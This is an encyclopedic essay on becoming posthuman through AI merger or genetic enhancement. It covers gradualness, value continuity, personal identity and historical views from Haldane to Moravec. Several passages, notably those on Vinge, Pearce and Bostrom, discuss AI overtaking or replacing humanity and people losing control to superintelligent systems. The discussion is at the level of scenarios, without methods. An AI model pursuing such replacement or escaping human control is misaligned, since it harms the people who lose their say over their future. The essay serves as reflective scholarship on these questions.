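# Becoming posthuman by merging with AI or by genetic enhancement, and whether keeping our values makes the change gradual

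## What "posthuman", "gradual" and "the same values" mean

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to go beyond the present human limits of health, lifespan, intellect and feeling. Transhumanists call the resulting beings posthuman and describe two main ways to create them: joining living brains to artificial intelligence (AI), and changing the genes of later generations. Many of them add that a gradual change that keeps human values would continue humanity, whereas handing the future to newly made minds would replace it. That argument depends on what "posthuman", "gradual" and "the same values" mean, and people use each of these terms in several ways.

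### Transhumanism and the posthuman

In *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and enhancing human capacities. The field studies the promises and dangers of the technologies involved. Bostrom presents the movement as an extension of humanism that adds technology to the older tools of education and culture. In his view, human beings are valuable for their aspirations, ideals, experiences and the kinds of lives they lead, rather than for their shape or the details of their biology. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to care more about preserving human values than about preserving human bodies.

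A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008) lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive), cognition (memory, reasoning and attention, and the ability to understand things like music, humour and mathematics) and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). A woman still fit and working at 170 would be posthuman even if her mind and moods were ordinary. A child whose parents picked her as an embryo for a slightly better memory would not be, because many unenhanced people remember just as well.

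This definition does not depend on ancestry. In the FAQ, Bostrom counts wholly synthetic AIs as possible posthumans, along with uploads (minds transferred from a brain to a computer) and biological humans who have gone through many small augmentations. He also warns that the existence of posthumans would not mean humans had disappeared. Posthumans could therefore exist without anyone having become one. Bostrom accordingly argues separately that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for us to become posthuman. His example is a man named Joe Bloggs, who may agree that Joseph Haydn had the better life. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would still not benefit Bloggs if the process erased his memories, goals and personality.

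David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects to defining posthumans by their improved capacities. The Borg of *Star Trek*, for example, are a collective with great cognitive power, but its members' own reflection and agency have been suppressed. They seem posthuman, but it is hard to say that anyone has been enhanced. Humans form a network with their languages, institutions and machines, and Roden defines a posthuman as something that technical alteration has enabled to live and reproduce outside that network, or a descendant of such a thing. The 170-year-old is posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's, because she still has her friends and her job. Bostrom's definition is more useful for asking what a person might turn into, because a person can gain a capacity without leaving the network.

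Critical posthumanists mean something different by "posthuman". Herbrechter (2026) explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that they criticise humanism and its picture of the human as exceptional, and do not aim to overcome human beings.

### The two routes

*The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a statement from the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, says that transhumanism as a philosophy does not recommend any particular technology, though it lists research on neural-computer interfaces among the relevant fields. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) gives genetic engineering and brain-machine interfaces as examples of what transhumanists promote.

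The genetic route means reaching posthuman capacities over generations through embryo selection or heritable gene editing. In selection, a clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose which to implant. In editing, scientists alter the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the child can pass the change on. Gene therapy on other cells in an adult's body is not heritable and is not part of this route. The parents decide on the change but do not undergo it themselves, and their child has never lived without it.

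Merger means joining a living person to AI so closely that the two work as one mind. It ranges from constant reliance on an AI system, through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it), to the replacement of brain tissue. The most extreme form is gradual uploading, in which artificial parts take over from the brain piece by piece while the person stays awake and active. Merger starts with an adult who already has memories, plans and values and can agree to or refuse each stage. It also adds a second source of thoughts, so one can ask whether a later opinion came from the person or the machine.

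### Four senses of "gradual"

A change can be gradual in the sense that it is slow. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that inherited genetic enhancement would take at least forty or fifty years to produce a significant number of enhanced adults. A change that takes decades gives a society time to notice and object, but it can still include jumps.

A change can also be gradual in the sense that each stage differs little from the one before. Such a change can be fast or slow. If surgeons could replace neurons one at a time and very fast, they might replace a whole brain in an afternoon. Small steps can also add up to a change of any size. Roden allows that posthumans might separate from human society by degrees, slowly compared with individual lifetimes, and still end up unable to take part in it.

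"Gradual" can also mean that a single subject goes through the whole change, with no point at which one subject stops and another begins. Languages and lineages change in small steps, but nobody undergoes the change from Latin to Italian. This sense has to assume little about identity, or it would settle the dispute in advance. Even if someone stays awake and active throughout an operation, it remains open whether the person who gets up from the table is the one who lay down.

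A change may also merely feel gradual. Felt gradualness is the impression, held by the person changed or by onlookers, that no break has occurred. A copy made overnight with all the original's memories would notice no break when it woke. The person and the onlookers may also disagree. Bostrom imagines someone in the early stages of enhancement who gives up weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones, with whom she can discuss things that now seem to her more significant than football. She might well experience this as growing up, while her old friends might feel that they had lost her.

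Philosophers sometimes call a change continuous without meaning that it is gradual. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, distinguishes thinkers who understand the posthuman by its relation to the human from those who see a leap to another kind of being. He places brain emulation, which runs a scanned brain as a computer model, with the first group because the model of cognition would remain human. Yet a single scan could supply the data for such a model, with no intermediate stages.

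### What can continue: persons, descent, values

The person continues if the individual at the end is the same individual who was there at the start. Many philosophers explain this by psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, character and belief that link a person at one time to a person at another. If such a chain is enough, changing in small steps helps a great deal, since each link holds. If the start and end must also be directly connected, the total amount of change matters, and changing slowly does not reduce it. Walter Glannon, whose argument Bostrom reports and rejects, requires direct connection and concludes that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not reach across it. Bostrom replies that he can easily conceive of projects lasting centuries, that old people often remember early adulthood well, and that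 by Glannon's reasoning it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up.

A line of descent can continue when no person does, as happens in every family. In the narrow sense, descendants are biological offspring. Roden proposes a wider sense, in which a descendant is anything that a technically mediated process produces from some part of the human network or from an earlier descendant. Gene-edited children, uploads and AIs all qualify. This is a sensible way to mark out what might come after us, but it includes nearly any successor that human technology produced, so it can't be used to distinguish continuation from replacement.

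Value continuity means that later beings care about much the same things as earlier ones because the earlier ones passed their values on to them. A civilisation in another galaxy that happened to value kindness would not count, because it did not inherit that value from humans. Nor would children who learned their parents' creed but later came to despise it. The opposite of value continuity is value drift, a change in values over time that those who held the earlier values did not choose or would not approve of.

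Whether a person's values stay "much the same" depends on how abstractly we describe them. Bostrom's enhanced person moves from watching television to playing the saxophone, and from talking about football to campaigning for political prisoners. Her values have changed if we describe them by how she spends her week, but they have hardly changed if we describe them as caring about friendship, enjoyment and other people. A more abstract description makes it easier to claim that her values are the same, but it also makes that claim less reassuring.

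We also can't simply take the heirs' word that they have kept the same values. Porter observes that transhumanists claim continuity with Plato, Aristotle and the Enlightenment, and that one obvious motive is to reassure critics who fear a break between human and posthuman. He reports Susan Levin's argument that transhumanists misread the ancients. On her reading, Plato and Aristotle thought an ideal could be approached but never reached, whereas transhumanists treat the posthuman as an ideal that technology can attain. If Levin is right, people can sincerely believe that they carry on a tradition's values while holding rather different ones.

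### Four cases

The table shows how these distinctions apply to four cases: a person educated over twenty years, a gene-edited grandchild, a brain replaced piece by piece, and an AI trained on human writing.

| | Educated person | Gene-edited grandchild | Brain replaced piece by piece | AI trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow? | Yes | Yes, two generations | Depends on the schedule | No, typically months |
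| Small steps? | Yes | Only if the edits are small | Yes | Yes in training; none from a human being |
| One unbroken subject? | Yes | No | Yes, in the thin sense | No |
| Felt as unbroken? | Usually | Perhaps by the family | Probably | Nobody goes through it; onlookers may differ |
| Same person? | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Line of descent? | Not at issue | Yes | In the wide sense | In the wide sense |
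| Values continue? | In part | Mainly through upbringing | Yes, if the parts work as the neurons did | In part at best; disputed |

No two columns match. The grandchild is the clearest case of descent, but the edit does not pass on any values. Her family does that by raising her, as it would have done anyway, although an edit that affected temperament might make her more or less ready to adopt them. The replaced brain is almost the opposite case, because the values are assumed to be kept but it is uncertain whether the person is the same. Developers do build the AI through very many small adjustments, but they start from an untrained program, so these steps do not connect it to any person. Education changes people's values considerably and nobody fears it, so keeping every value can hardly be the condition for a change to be acceptable.

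### Three claims in one argument

Transhumanists who appeal to gradual change often argue that if the change is gradual and we keep our values, we will still be ourselves and nothing will have replaced us. This argument combines three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The psychological claim is that keeping our values makes the change feel gradual. Researchers can test this by asking people about their impressions. It is not obviously true, since someone who woke up with her values intact and a mind that ran a thousand times faster would be unlikely to feel that she had changed gradually. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the change is in fact gradual.

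The metaphysical claim is that gradual change preserves the person, and Bostrom makes a more careful version of it. He argues that the case for preserved identity is strongest if the change adds capacities without sacrificing old ones, comes gradually over an extended period, proceeds by steps that the person freely and competently chooses, leaves the old capacities usable, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires, keeps many of her relationships, and fits her own story of her life. Gradualness is one of seven conditions, and he does not insist on all of them. Some of the others, such as free choice, seem to bear less on whether she survives than on whether she would recognise the new life as her own, and Bostrom means the list to cover both. He also describes a case in which gradualness is unnecessary. A treatment stops a sleeper's ageing in a single night, and afterwards he would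 plainly still be himself. In the FAQ, Bostrom describes it as widely accepted that a person survives if certain patterns last, including memories, values and emotional dispositions, and if earlier stages help to cause later ones. On that view, keeping one's values is part of surviving, so a claim about values is easily taken as a claim about whether the person survives.

The ethical claim is that gradual change with kept values is not replacement. It is about humanity and does not depend on the metaphysical claim. Every member of a generation dies, their children keep much of what they cared about, and no one says that humanity has been replaced. But suppose that over three centuries people had fewer and fewer children, until there were none, while AIs brought up on human books went on caring about what those people had cared about. The change would be slow and come in small steps, and the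 values would last. Some successionists, who hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, might welcome it. Anyone who would still call it replacement has to name something other than values that was lost, such as the persons themselves, biological descent, or perhaps the agreement of the people who were there at the start.

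## 1923 to 2014: how the two routes were first described

Two British scientists had described both routes by 1929, and the second disagreed with the first. Later writers added dates and mechanisms, and disagreed about what would happen to people who stayed as they were. That disagreement matters to the argument from gradual change, because a change can be gradual for those who undergo it and still replace everyone else.

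### Haldane: choosing who has descendants

In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a society at Cambridge, and published an expanded version as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924). Near the beginning he recalls the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines will take over one human activity after another and finally replace people as masters of the planet. The idea that machines could replace people is therefore at least as old as either route. Haldane's own main forecast, though, is about biology.

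He presents most of it as extracts from an essay that a "rather stupid undergraduate" will read to his supervisor 150 years later. In the essay, two researchers produce the first child grown wholly outside a mother's body in 1951, which Haldane calls ectogenesis. (The first child conceived outside the body was born in 1978, and her mother carried her.) The researchers keep an ovary alive in fluid, fertilise the eggs and spend four years working out how to nourish the embryo. By the undergraduate's day, an ovary lasts as long as twenty years and yields one egg a month, of which 90 per cent can be fertilised. That comes to about 216 embryos from one woman, so a small, strictly selected proportion of men and women can produce the whole next generation. The undergraduate reports startling gains in each generation, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft.

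In this story, Haldane explicitly applies animal breeding to people, without any gene editing. Those who fail the selection go on living, but others supply the next generation. The undergraduate narrator does not regret their exclusion. He thinks civilisation would have collapsed without selection because "less desirable" people were having more children. Haldane mentions fierce popular opposition but has the narrator dismiss it.

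Speaking for himself, Haldane adds that selective breeding might one day change a nation's character as quickly as its institutions. He jokingly imagines political parties three hundred years in the future promising voters more musicians, more girls, or a prehensile tail for their great-grandchildren. But voters would be choosing the character of the next voters, who would then choose by their own values, and after a few generations the result might be something the first voters would have hated. Haldane doesn't discuss this problem. He says only that he is Victorian enough to hope that family life may be spared, and that his dreams are perhaps bad ones.

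### Bernal: a brain in a cylinder, and a divided humanity

The physicist J. D. Bernal thought breeding was a poor method. In *The Flesh*, the third chapter of *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he conceded that Haldane's approach might produce as much variety among people as breeders have produced in dogs and goldfish, and perhaps new species. But it would be slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do. Bernal preferred to alter the living body directly. He saw this as continuing a very old practice, since an ape-ancestor holding a stone and a clerk wearing spectacles had both already added a foreign object to the working body. He thought the decisive step would be to put such objects inside living tissue.

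In what Bernal calls a fable, a physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between giving up his body and dying. Surgeons keep his brain alive in circulating blood and connect its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives electrical signals. Bernal then suggests that people might reach the same state more gradually, by retraining spare nerves to serve new sense organs for infra-red light or radio waves. If the early cases found life tolerable, the operation could become the normal start to the second half of life. A person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. After an unpleasant period of surgery and re-education, they would become a brain in a short rigid cylinder with detachable limbs and instruments. The brain might then last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years.

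Bernal thought joining two brains would be no harder in principle than joining a brain to a machine, so he expected permanent groups of connected minds. Older members would pass nearly all their memories and feelings to the group before they died, and newer members would replace them. Bernal says that such a compound mind would be immortal, barring accidents, and would keep "the continuity of the self", but it is unclear whose self he means. The group would clearly continue, but it would also continue if each member died in the ordinary way and left a detailed record of their memories and feelings.

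The last stage most resembles what later writers call gradual uploading. Synthetic material would take over memory and reflexes bit by bit, and Bernal asserts that replacing an organic brain cell with an artificial one would not break the continuity of consciousness. He gives no argument for this, though the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a famous one in the 1980s. The chapter ends with the old line of life dwindling and giving way to a new one that keeps none of its substance but "all of the spirit of the old". Bernal adds that the change might be as gradual and imperceptible as the first appearance of life on earth.

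That is already most of the argument that transhumanists make today, and Bernal undermined it two chapters later. Body and mind evolved together, he writes, so altering the body is bound to alter the mind in ways nobody can predict, and people will probably go ahead without considering the psychological effects. Sexual instincts would change beyond recognition, people would switch feelings on to suit the task in hand, and joining minds would impair the ego itself. He adds that in reaching the future we want, we become different, and "becoming different we desire something new". He welcomes this, because he regards daring and experiment as the essential quality of life. The "spirit" may well last if it consists of those two things, but they are a very small part of what people care about, and a reader of 1929 who valued her marriage and her garden would find neither in the cylinder.

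Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, and he did not expect everyone to take part. The scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves. The rest would live in peace and plenty, and might not notice that anything important had happened until it was too late to act. Bernal thought that science's need for recruits and money from the wider population, and scientists' feeling that they belong to it, worked against such a split, but he expected both forces to weaken. After that, the altered beings might reduce the numbers of the unaltered until they were no longer a serious inconvenience, or might move into space and leave the earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

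Bernal notices that people could describe the same events either as a new species leaving humanity behind or as "the humanity that counts" changing together and leaving behind those too stupid or stubborn to follow. The second description makes the transition continuous only by excluding nine people in ten from the humanity that counts.

### Huxley: the species as a whole, and eugenics

The biologist Julian Huxley gave the movement its name and rejected the idea of a split. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) traces his use of the word to a 1951 lecture and corrects the common belief that he had used it in 1927. His best-known statement of the idea is the short essay *Transhumanism* (1957). Huxley writes there that human beings find themselves in charge of the future of evolution on earth, as if someone had appointed them managing director without asking. The species can transcend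 itself "in its entirety, as humanity", not only through a few individuals. He defines transhumanism as man remaining man while transcending himself, by realising new possibilities of and for human nature.

Huxley's essay is vague about means. He wants better education, less ugly towns, wider access to techniques of spiritual experience and a policy to restrain population growth, but he mentions no machines in the body and no operations on genes. Yet he expects man to remain man while reaching an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human from several hundred thousand years ago. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes the project as an attempt to unite the idea that human beings contain some core essence or potential with the idea that human evolution is unfinished. Together, these ideas imply that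 something in us will last but leave open how much.

In one sentence of the essay, Huxley says that society must aim at the "quality of people, not mere quantity". He does not use the word eugenics, but he had used it freely elsewhere. In *Eugenics and Society*, his 1936 lecture to Britain's Eugenics Society, he said that eugenics would inevitably become part of the religion of the future. He also called for ways to identify "genetically inferior stocks" and to make superior ones reproduce faster, and argued that neither was possible without changing the social system.

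As the historian Bernhardt-Radu recounts in *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, Huxley reasoned that poverty hides ability, so no one could tell which differences were inherited until everyone had a decent environment. He campaigned against Nazi race theory, arguing that individuals within a race differ more than races do, and he was vice-president of the Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944. In 1946, as the first director of the United Nations cultural agency UNESCO, he wrote a pamphlet that made eugenic improvement part of the agency's philosophy. UNESCO's preparatory commission refused to adopt the pamphlet and labelled it his personal view.

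Supporters of the genetic route still use the pamphlet's argument about averages. Huxley reasoned that if the mean IQ rose from 100 to 120, people with an IQ of 160 would become much more common. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 31,600 scores above 160 when the mean is 100, and about one in 260 when the mean is 120, an increase of roughly 120 times. This calculation assumes that someone could bring about the shift. Huxley's method was to discourage the less "endowed" from having children.

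Most of the 1957 essay is about wasted talent and dull schooling, so it would be unfair to call it a eugenic tract in disguise. But Huxley had not abandoned eugenics, and he addressed the Eugenics Society again five years later, in *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective* (1962). *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates on the new biology, counts Huxley, Haldane and the geneticist Hermann Muller as prominent proponents of eugenics. Muller promoted artificial insemination with sperm from men he thought superior, which he called "germinal choice". For all three, improving the species meant that some people would contribute much more to it than others. Humanity could therefore advance "in its entirety", as Huxley put it, even if many people then alive had no descendants in it.

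### Vinge: build a mind or enlarge one

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) shortened the timescale from centuries to decades. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued at a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because the usual models of the future would stop working there. A mind cleverer than ours could design an even cleverer one in less time. The thirty years ended in 2023, though Vinge also said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

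He listed four ways it could come about: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" along with their users, interfaces could become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. He mainly contrasted artificial intelligence with what he called intelligence amplification, in which people think better with the help of machines. He thought amplification was probably easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, and adding to something that works should be simpler than understanding what we are and then building all of it from nothing.

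Many of Vinge's proposals were modest. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, that artists work jointly with graphics programs, and that engineers let people use a network away from a desk. His more ambitious proposals involved direct links to the brain. He judged that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, because electrodes inserted into a fully developed brain would have nothing suitable to connect to. Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain would grow around the electrodes. If applied to people, that method would remove the adult consent that distinguishes merger from the genetic route.

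Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove the safer path, but he reports with some regret that he could not show this. One informal reviewer of the paper pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". People carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "fang and talon" at its core. An amplified human would keep jealousy and the wish to dominate along with better values, so value continuity is reassuring only if the good values prevail over the bad.

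For unaltered humans, the worst outcomes Vinge considers are extinction and a world in which minds of roughly human ability survive as specialised components in larger systems. The best outcome he considers is that humans become their own successors and treat those who stay behind kindly, perhaps even letting them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. He has doubts about this outcome too. He thinks a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. If it kept growing, it would eventually contain everything the original person was and vastly more, and he asks what fellow-feeling it could have with that person when it looked back.

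### Kurzweil: merger on a timetable

The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term "Singularity" and much of his reasoning, and expected humans to merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. From this trend he predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. He sets the Singularity in 2045, when he expects the non-biological intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

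The stages overlap, but genetics and biotechnology come first. Kurzweil values them mainly for keeping people who are already adults healthy until the later stages arrive. Nanotechnology follows, with robots the size of blood cells that enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. Strong AI is the third and most powerful stage. People would first use the nanobots for virtual reality generated from inside the nervous system, and later for thinking. The artificial part of each mind would keep doubling while the biological part stayed about the same size, so most of a person's thinking would eventually happen in the artificial part.

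Kurzweil restated the scheme in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and kept both dates. He predicts that during the 2030s nanobots will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to simulated neurons in remote computers. AI would then be an extension of the people who use it, so they would not have to compete with it. His dates for AI rest on a long record of measured exponential growth in computing, but his dates for merger also depend on nanobots that can link living neurons to a network. These remain hypothetical, and a trend in the price of computation is not enough to predict when surgeons or engineers will have them.

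In his talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge lists Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. This is slow only compared with a hard takeoff, which takes hours or days. Kurzweil thinks the result would still be a human civilisation, because he believes wanting to go beyond present limits is what distinguishes humans. Like Bernal's "spirit", this description is so general that almost any ambitious successor would meet it. Also, if the added part of a mind does a thousand times as much thinking as the original brain, the values of the whole may depend largely on how engineers built the addition.

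He expected few people to refuse for long, since new technologies start out expensive and poor and become cheap and good. His earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), forecasts that by 2099 people without neural implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversation with people who have them, though nobody will expel or harm them for refusing.

### Pearce: three futures compared

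In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, an essay subtitled "co-evolution, fusion or replacement", the philosopher David Pearce compares three futures. In the fusion scenario, which he associates with Kurzweil, people and machines merge until they are no longer distinct. In the replacement scenario, a program that can improve its own code undergoes an intelligence explosion and leaves humans behind or destroys them. Pearce accepts neither and favours co-evolution, which he had described in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012).

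In that third future, people edit their own genetic source code. They begin with single genes, go on to clusters and eventually alter hundreds together, using AI to analyse the effects. Each round of improvements makes people better at making the next, as it would in the software version. Pearce includes both adults who alter their own body cells and parents who choose or edit embryos. Adults who could safely rewrite their own brains would speed up the process, because they would not have to wait the twenty years or so that a child takes to become a geneticist.

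His case against the other two futures rests on the claim that a digital mind would have no unified point of view. When someone sees a red ball rolling, different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and movement, but the person has a single experience of all three. Philosophers and neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Pearce holds that digital computers cannot bind experiences in this way, whatever program they run. If he is right, an upload would not be a conscious subject, and people could merge with AI only through implants that serve a living brain. An AI that replaced humans would lack a whole dimension of intelligence, the understanding of what experiences are like.

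Many philosophers of mind reject the premise because they think consciousness depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Even if Pearce is right, his premise better supports the claim that replacement would be a disaster than the claim that it won't happen. A system without experiences might still design better weapons or run a company more cheaply than any person, and people can lose control of their future to such a system.

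Pearce is unusual in wanting to change one part of human nature very deeply while leaving most values alone. He hopes to end suffering by raising the level of mood to which people return after good or bad events. He argues that this need not disturb anyone's preferences, since a woman who likes Mozart better than football can go on doing so when she enjoys both more. This neatly separates a change of feeling from a change of values, but it assumes that dissatisfaction does little to shape what people care about. Pearce also expects a full superintelligence to treat unenhanced people well because it would understand the perspectives of weaker minds from the inside. Such understanding may help, but it is possible to understand someone well and still hurt them deliberately.

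### Bostrom: which path arrives first

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares these competing visions as technologies. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and asks which paths could produce one. His reasons imply an order, with AI first, then brain emulation, then biological enhancement, and brain-computer interfaces last, though he gives no numbered ranking.

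AI comes first because its designers can use any method that works, and because its hardware has more room to improve. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 120 metres a second, far below the speed of light, and computers can be much larger than brains. These facts support a high upper limit on AI's abilities, but they are little help in predicting how soon anyone will reach it. Bostrom stressed that the missing ideas might come quickly or take a very long time.

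Whole brain emulation would require very detailed scans and powerful computers, but engineers would only have to understand how the brain's parts behave, not how it thinks. Bostrom expected the equipment to take more than about fifteen years to develop. He also thought that partial success might help AI researchers first, by showing them methods the brain uses that they could copy without emulating a particular person.

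Genetic selection is nearly the reverse case. Bostrom considered it clearly feasible and had worked out how much choosing among embryos might achieve. It would rank much higher if the paths were ranked by how surely they would produce some improvement. But selected children have to grow up, and further gains normally require another generation. A laboratory could shorten the process by deriving eggs and sperm from selected embryos and breeding several generations in dishes, if scientists learned to do so safely. Even then the result would be a biological brain, and Bostrom expected at best a weak form of superintelligence. Interfaces rank last because implants carry surgical risks and would give a healthy person little that a screen does not.

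Bostrom expected people to feel pressure to take the genetic route. Once some countries had visibly abler children, others would fear falling behind intellectually, and parents would see selected children taking the places at the best schools. The abler generation would also go into science, including AI research. On his account, successful genetic enhancement would therefore hasten the arrival of machines likely to overtake it, though he thought cleverer people would also have a better chance of making those machines safe.

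## 1984 to 2014: whether a person survives being replaced piece by piece

Forecasters from Bernal to Kurzweil assumed that the people who began the change would survive it. Between 1984 and 2014, several philosophers and a roboticist argued for and against this assumption. They asked whether the person would survive, which is a separate question from whether her values would. All of a patient's loyalties and ambitions could survive an operation even if the person who woke up with them was someone else.

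### Parfit: how far small changes can lead

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared two accounts of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one: psychological continuity (the psychological criterion) and the continued existence of enough of the brain and body (the physical criterion). He tested both by imagining long ranges of operations, with each operation slightly more drastic than the one before, and asking which ones the patient would survive.

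Parfit started from an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A surgeon tells a prisoner to expect great pain. While the pain lasts, the surgeon will erase all the prisoner's memories, then give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, then give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to dread the pain less. He still expects to feel it himself, even though almost no psychological continuity will remain. He would at least remember the previous few moments throughout, so Parfit removes that link by having him black out briefly after the amnesia. This does not seem to make the later pain any less his.

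Parfit then divides this case into what he calls the psychological spectrum. The surgeon now has many switches, and the operations differ in how many he flips. Flipping the first two would make the patient lose a few memories, gain a few of Napoleon's, become more bad-tempered and stop being upset by the sight of people being killed. Flipping all of them would produce someone wholly like Napoleon. The patient clearly survives the loss of a few memories. If he survives a given number of switches, it is hard to believe that one more would end his existence. But if no single switch ends his existence, he survives all of them, so psychological continuity is not necessary for survival.

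The same form of reasoning also proves that a single grain of sand is a heap, if we start with a heap, assume that a heap minus one grain is still a heap, and keep removing grains. Parfit does not try to solve this puzzle in general. He says we can simply decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. But a patient facing an operation in the middle of the spectrum, knowing that whoever wakes up will be in agony, cannot simply decide whether he will be the one who feels it.

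In the physical spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of the patient's cells with exact duplicates. Near one end they replace 1 per cent, in the middle 50 per cent, and at the far end they destroy the whole body and build a replica out of new matter. Whoever wakes up has the patient's memories and character in every case. One could say that in the middle there is no answer to whether he is the patient, that a sharp line nobody could find separates the cases where he is from those where he isn't, or that he is the patient in every case. Parfit reports that most people find the last option the least implausible, which would mean that physical continuity is not necessary for survival either.

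He adds that no experiment could settle the matter. Anyone who woke up after losing half his cells would tend to believe he was the patient, because he would have the patient's memories. The feeling that a change was gradual therefore can't prove that the patient survived, since the person who woke up would sincerely report that he felt no break in either case.

In the combined spectrum, surgeons replace some of a patient's cells with different ones, modelled on a record of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. If they replace only a few, the person who wakes up lacks some of the patient's memories, has some apparent memories of Garbo's life, enjoys acting, and has eyes a little more like hers. At the far end of the range, the surgeons destroy the patient and build a replica of Garbo, who is plainly someone else, so the patient does not survive every operation. Either a few cells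 and one small psychological change make the difference between life and death, and no evidence could show which ones, or there are some operations for which the question of whether the patient survives has no answer.

Parfit chose the second conclusion. We have much evidence that psychological connections can weaken by degrees, and no evidence that replacing more and more of a brain would make no difference up to some point, after which an entirely different person would wake up. He concedes that an indivisible soul could have produced such a sharp line. A patient who knew how many of her cells would remain, and which memories and traits would last, would already know everything. If she then asked whether the survivor would be her, she would be asking what Parfit calls an empty question.

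Many people find this hard to believe. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a page of course notes, summarizes an objection from Williams that if it could be indeterminate whether I am a certain person, it would also be indeterminate whether I see the white room she sees, and that is impossible. Parfit admits that being "partly" the person in agony makes no sense to most of us, but he replies that a hidden line between life and death is even harder to believe in.

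Parfit also thought that when we hope to survive, what matters is a psychological relation to a future person, not identity. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a woman's brain into two bodies and both patients wake up. They are two people, so they cannot both be her, but each is as closely connected with her as a single survivor might have been. The relation can therefore hold between one person and two others, and it can also be stronger or weaker. Parfit concluded that dying and leaving a replica would be about as good as ordinary survival.

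All these spectra are ranges of alternative operations, each done all at once. Parfit remarks that if all the matter in a body were replaced in a long series of small steps, while the brain went on working normally, physical continuity would remain unbroken, as with a ship that consists entirely of new wood after fifty years of repairs. Gradual change can therefore help a patient who wants to satisfy the physical criterion. It does much less for a patient who is being turned into Greta Garbo, because hardly anything of her would be left at the end, even though she might never notice a break if only a few cells changed each day.

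### Moravec's surgeon

The roboticist Hans Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to become posthuman himself. He described a way to do it in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and again in an article adapted from it, *After Life* (1989). He complained that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He rejected genetic engineering because it would redesign later generations rather than "you and I, personally", and because their brains would still consist of neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He wanted to move the mind out of the brain, since putting a brain into a robot body would fix most physical limitations but leave the brain's fixed intelligence as it was.

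In his story, the patient lies fully conscious, under local anaesthetic, beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens her skull and lays a hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres of tissue and pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer. It then feeds the program the inputs the tissue receives and adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly. A screen shows any discrepancies.

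Then the patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it several times and should feel no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and cuts away the tissue, which no longer affects anything. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre deeper and the process starts again. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and dark and then opens her eyes in an artificial body of her choice. Moravec says she has not lost consciousness or even her train of thought.

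Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990 and found this passage horrific. He also doubted the test, because a patient might well fail to notice when a small part of her cortex stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less of her would remain to notice anything, and her awareness might disappear without her reporting a problem.

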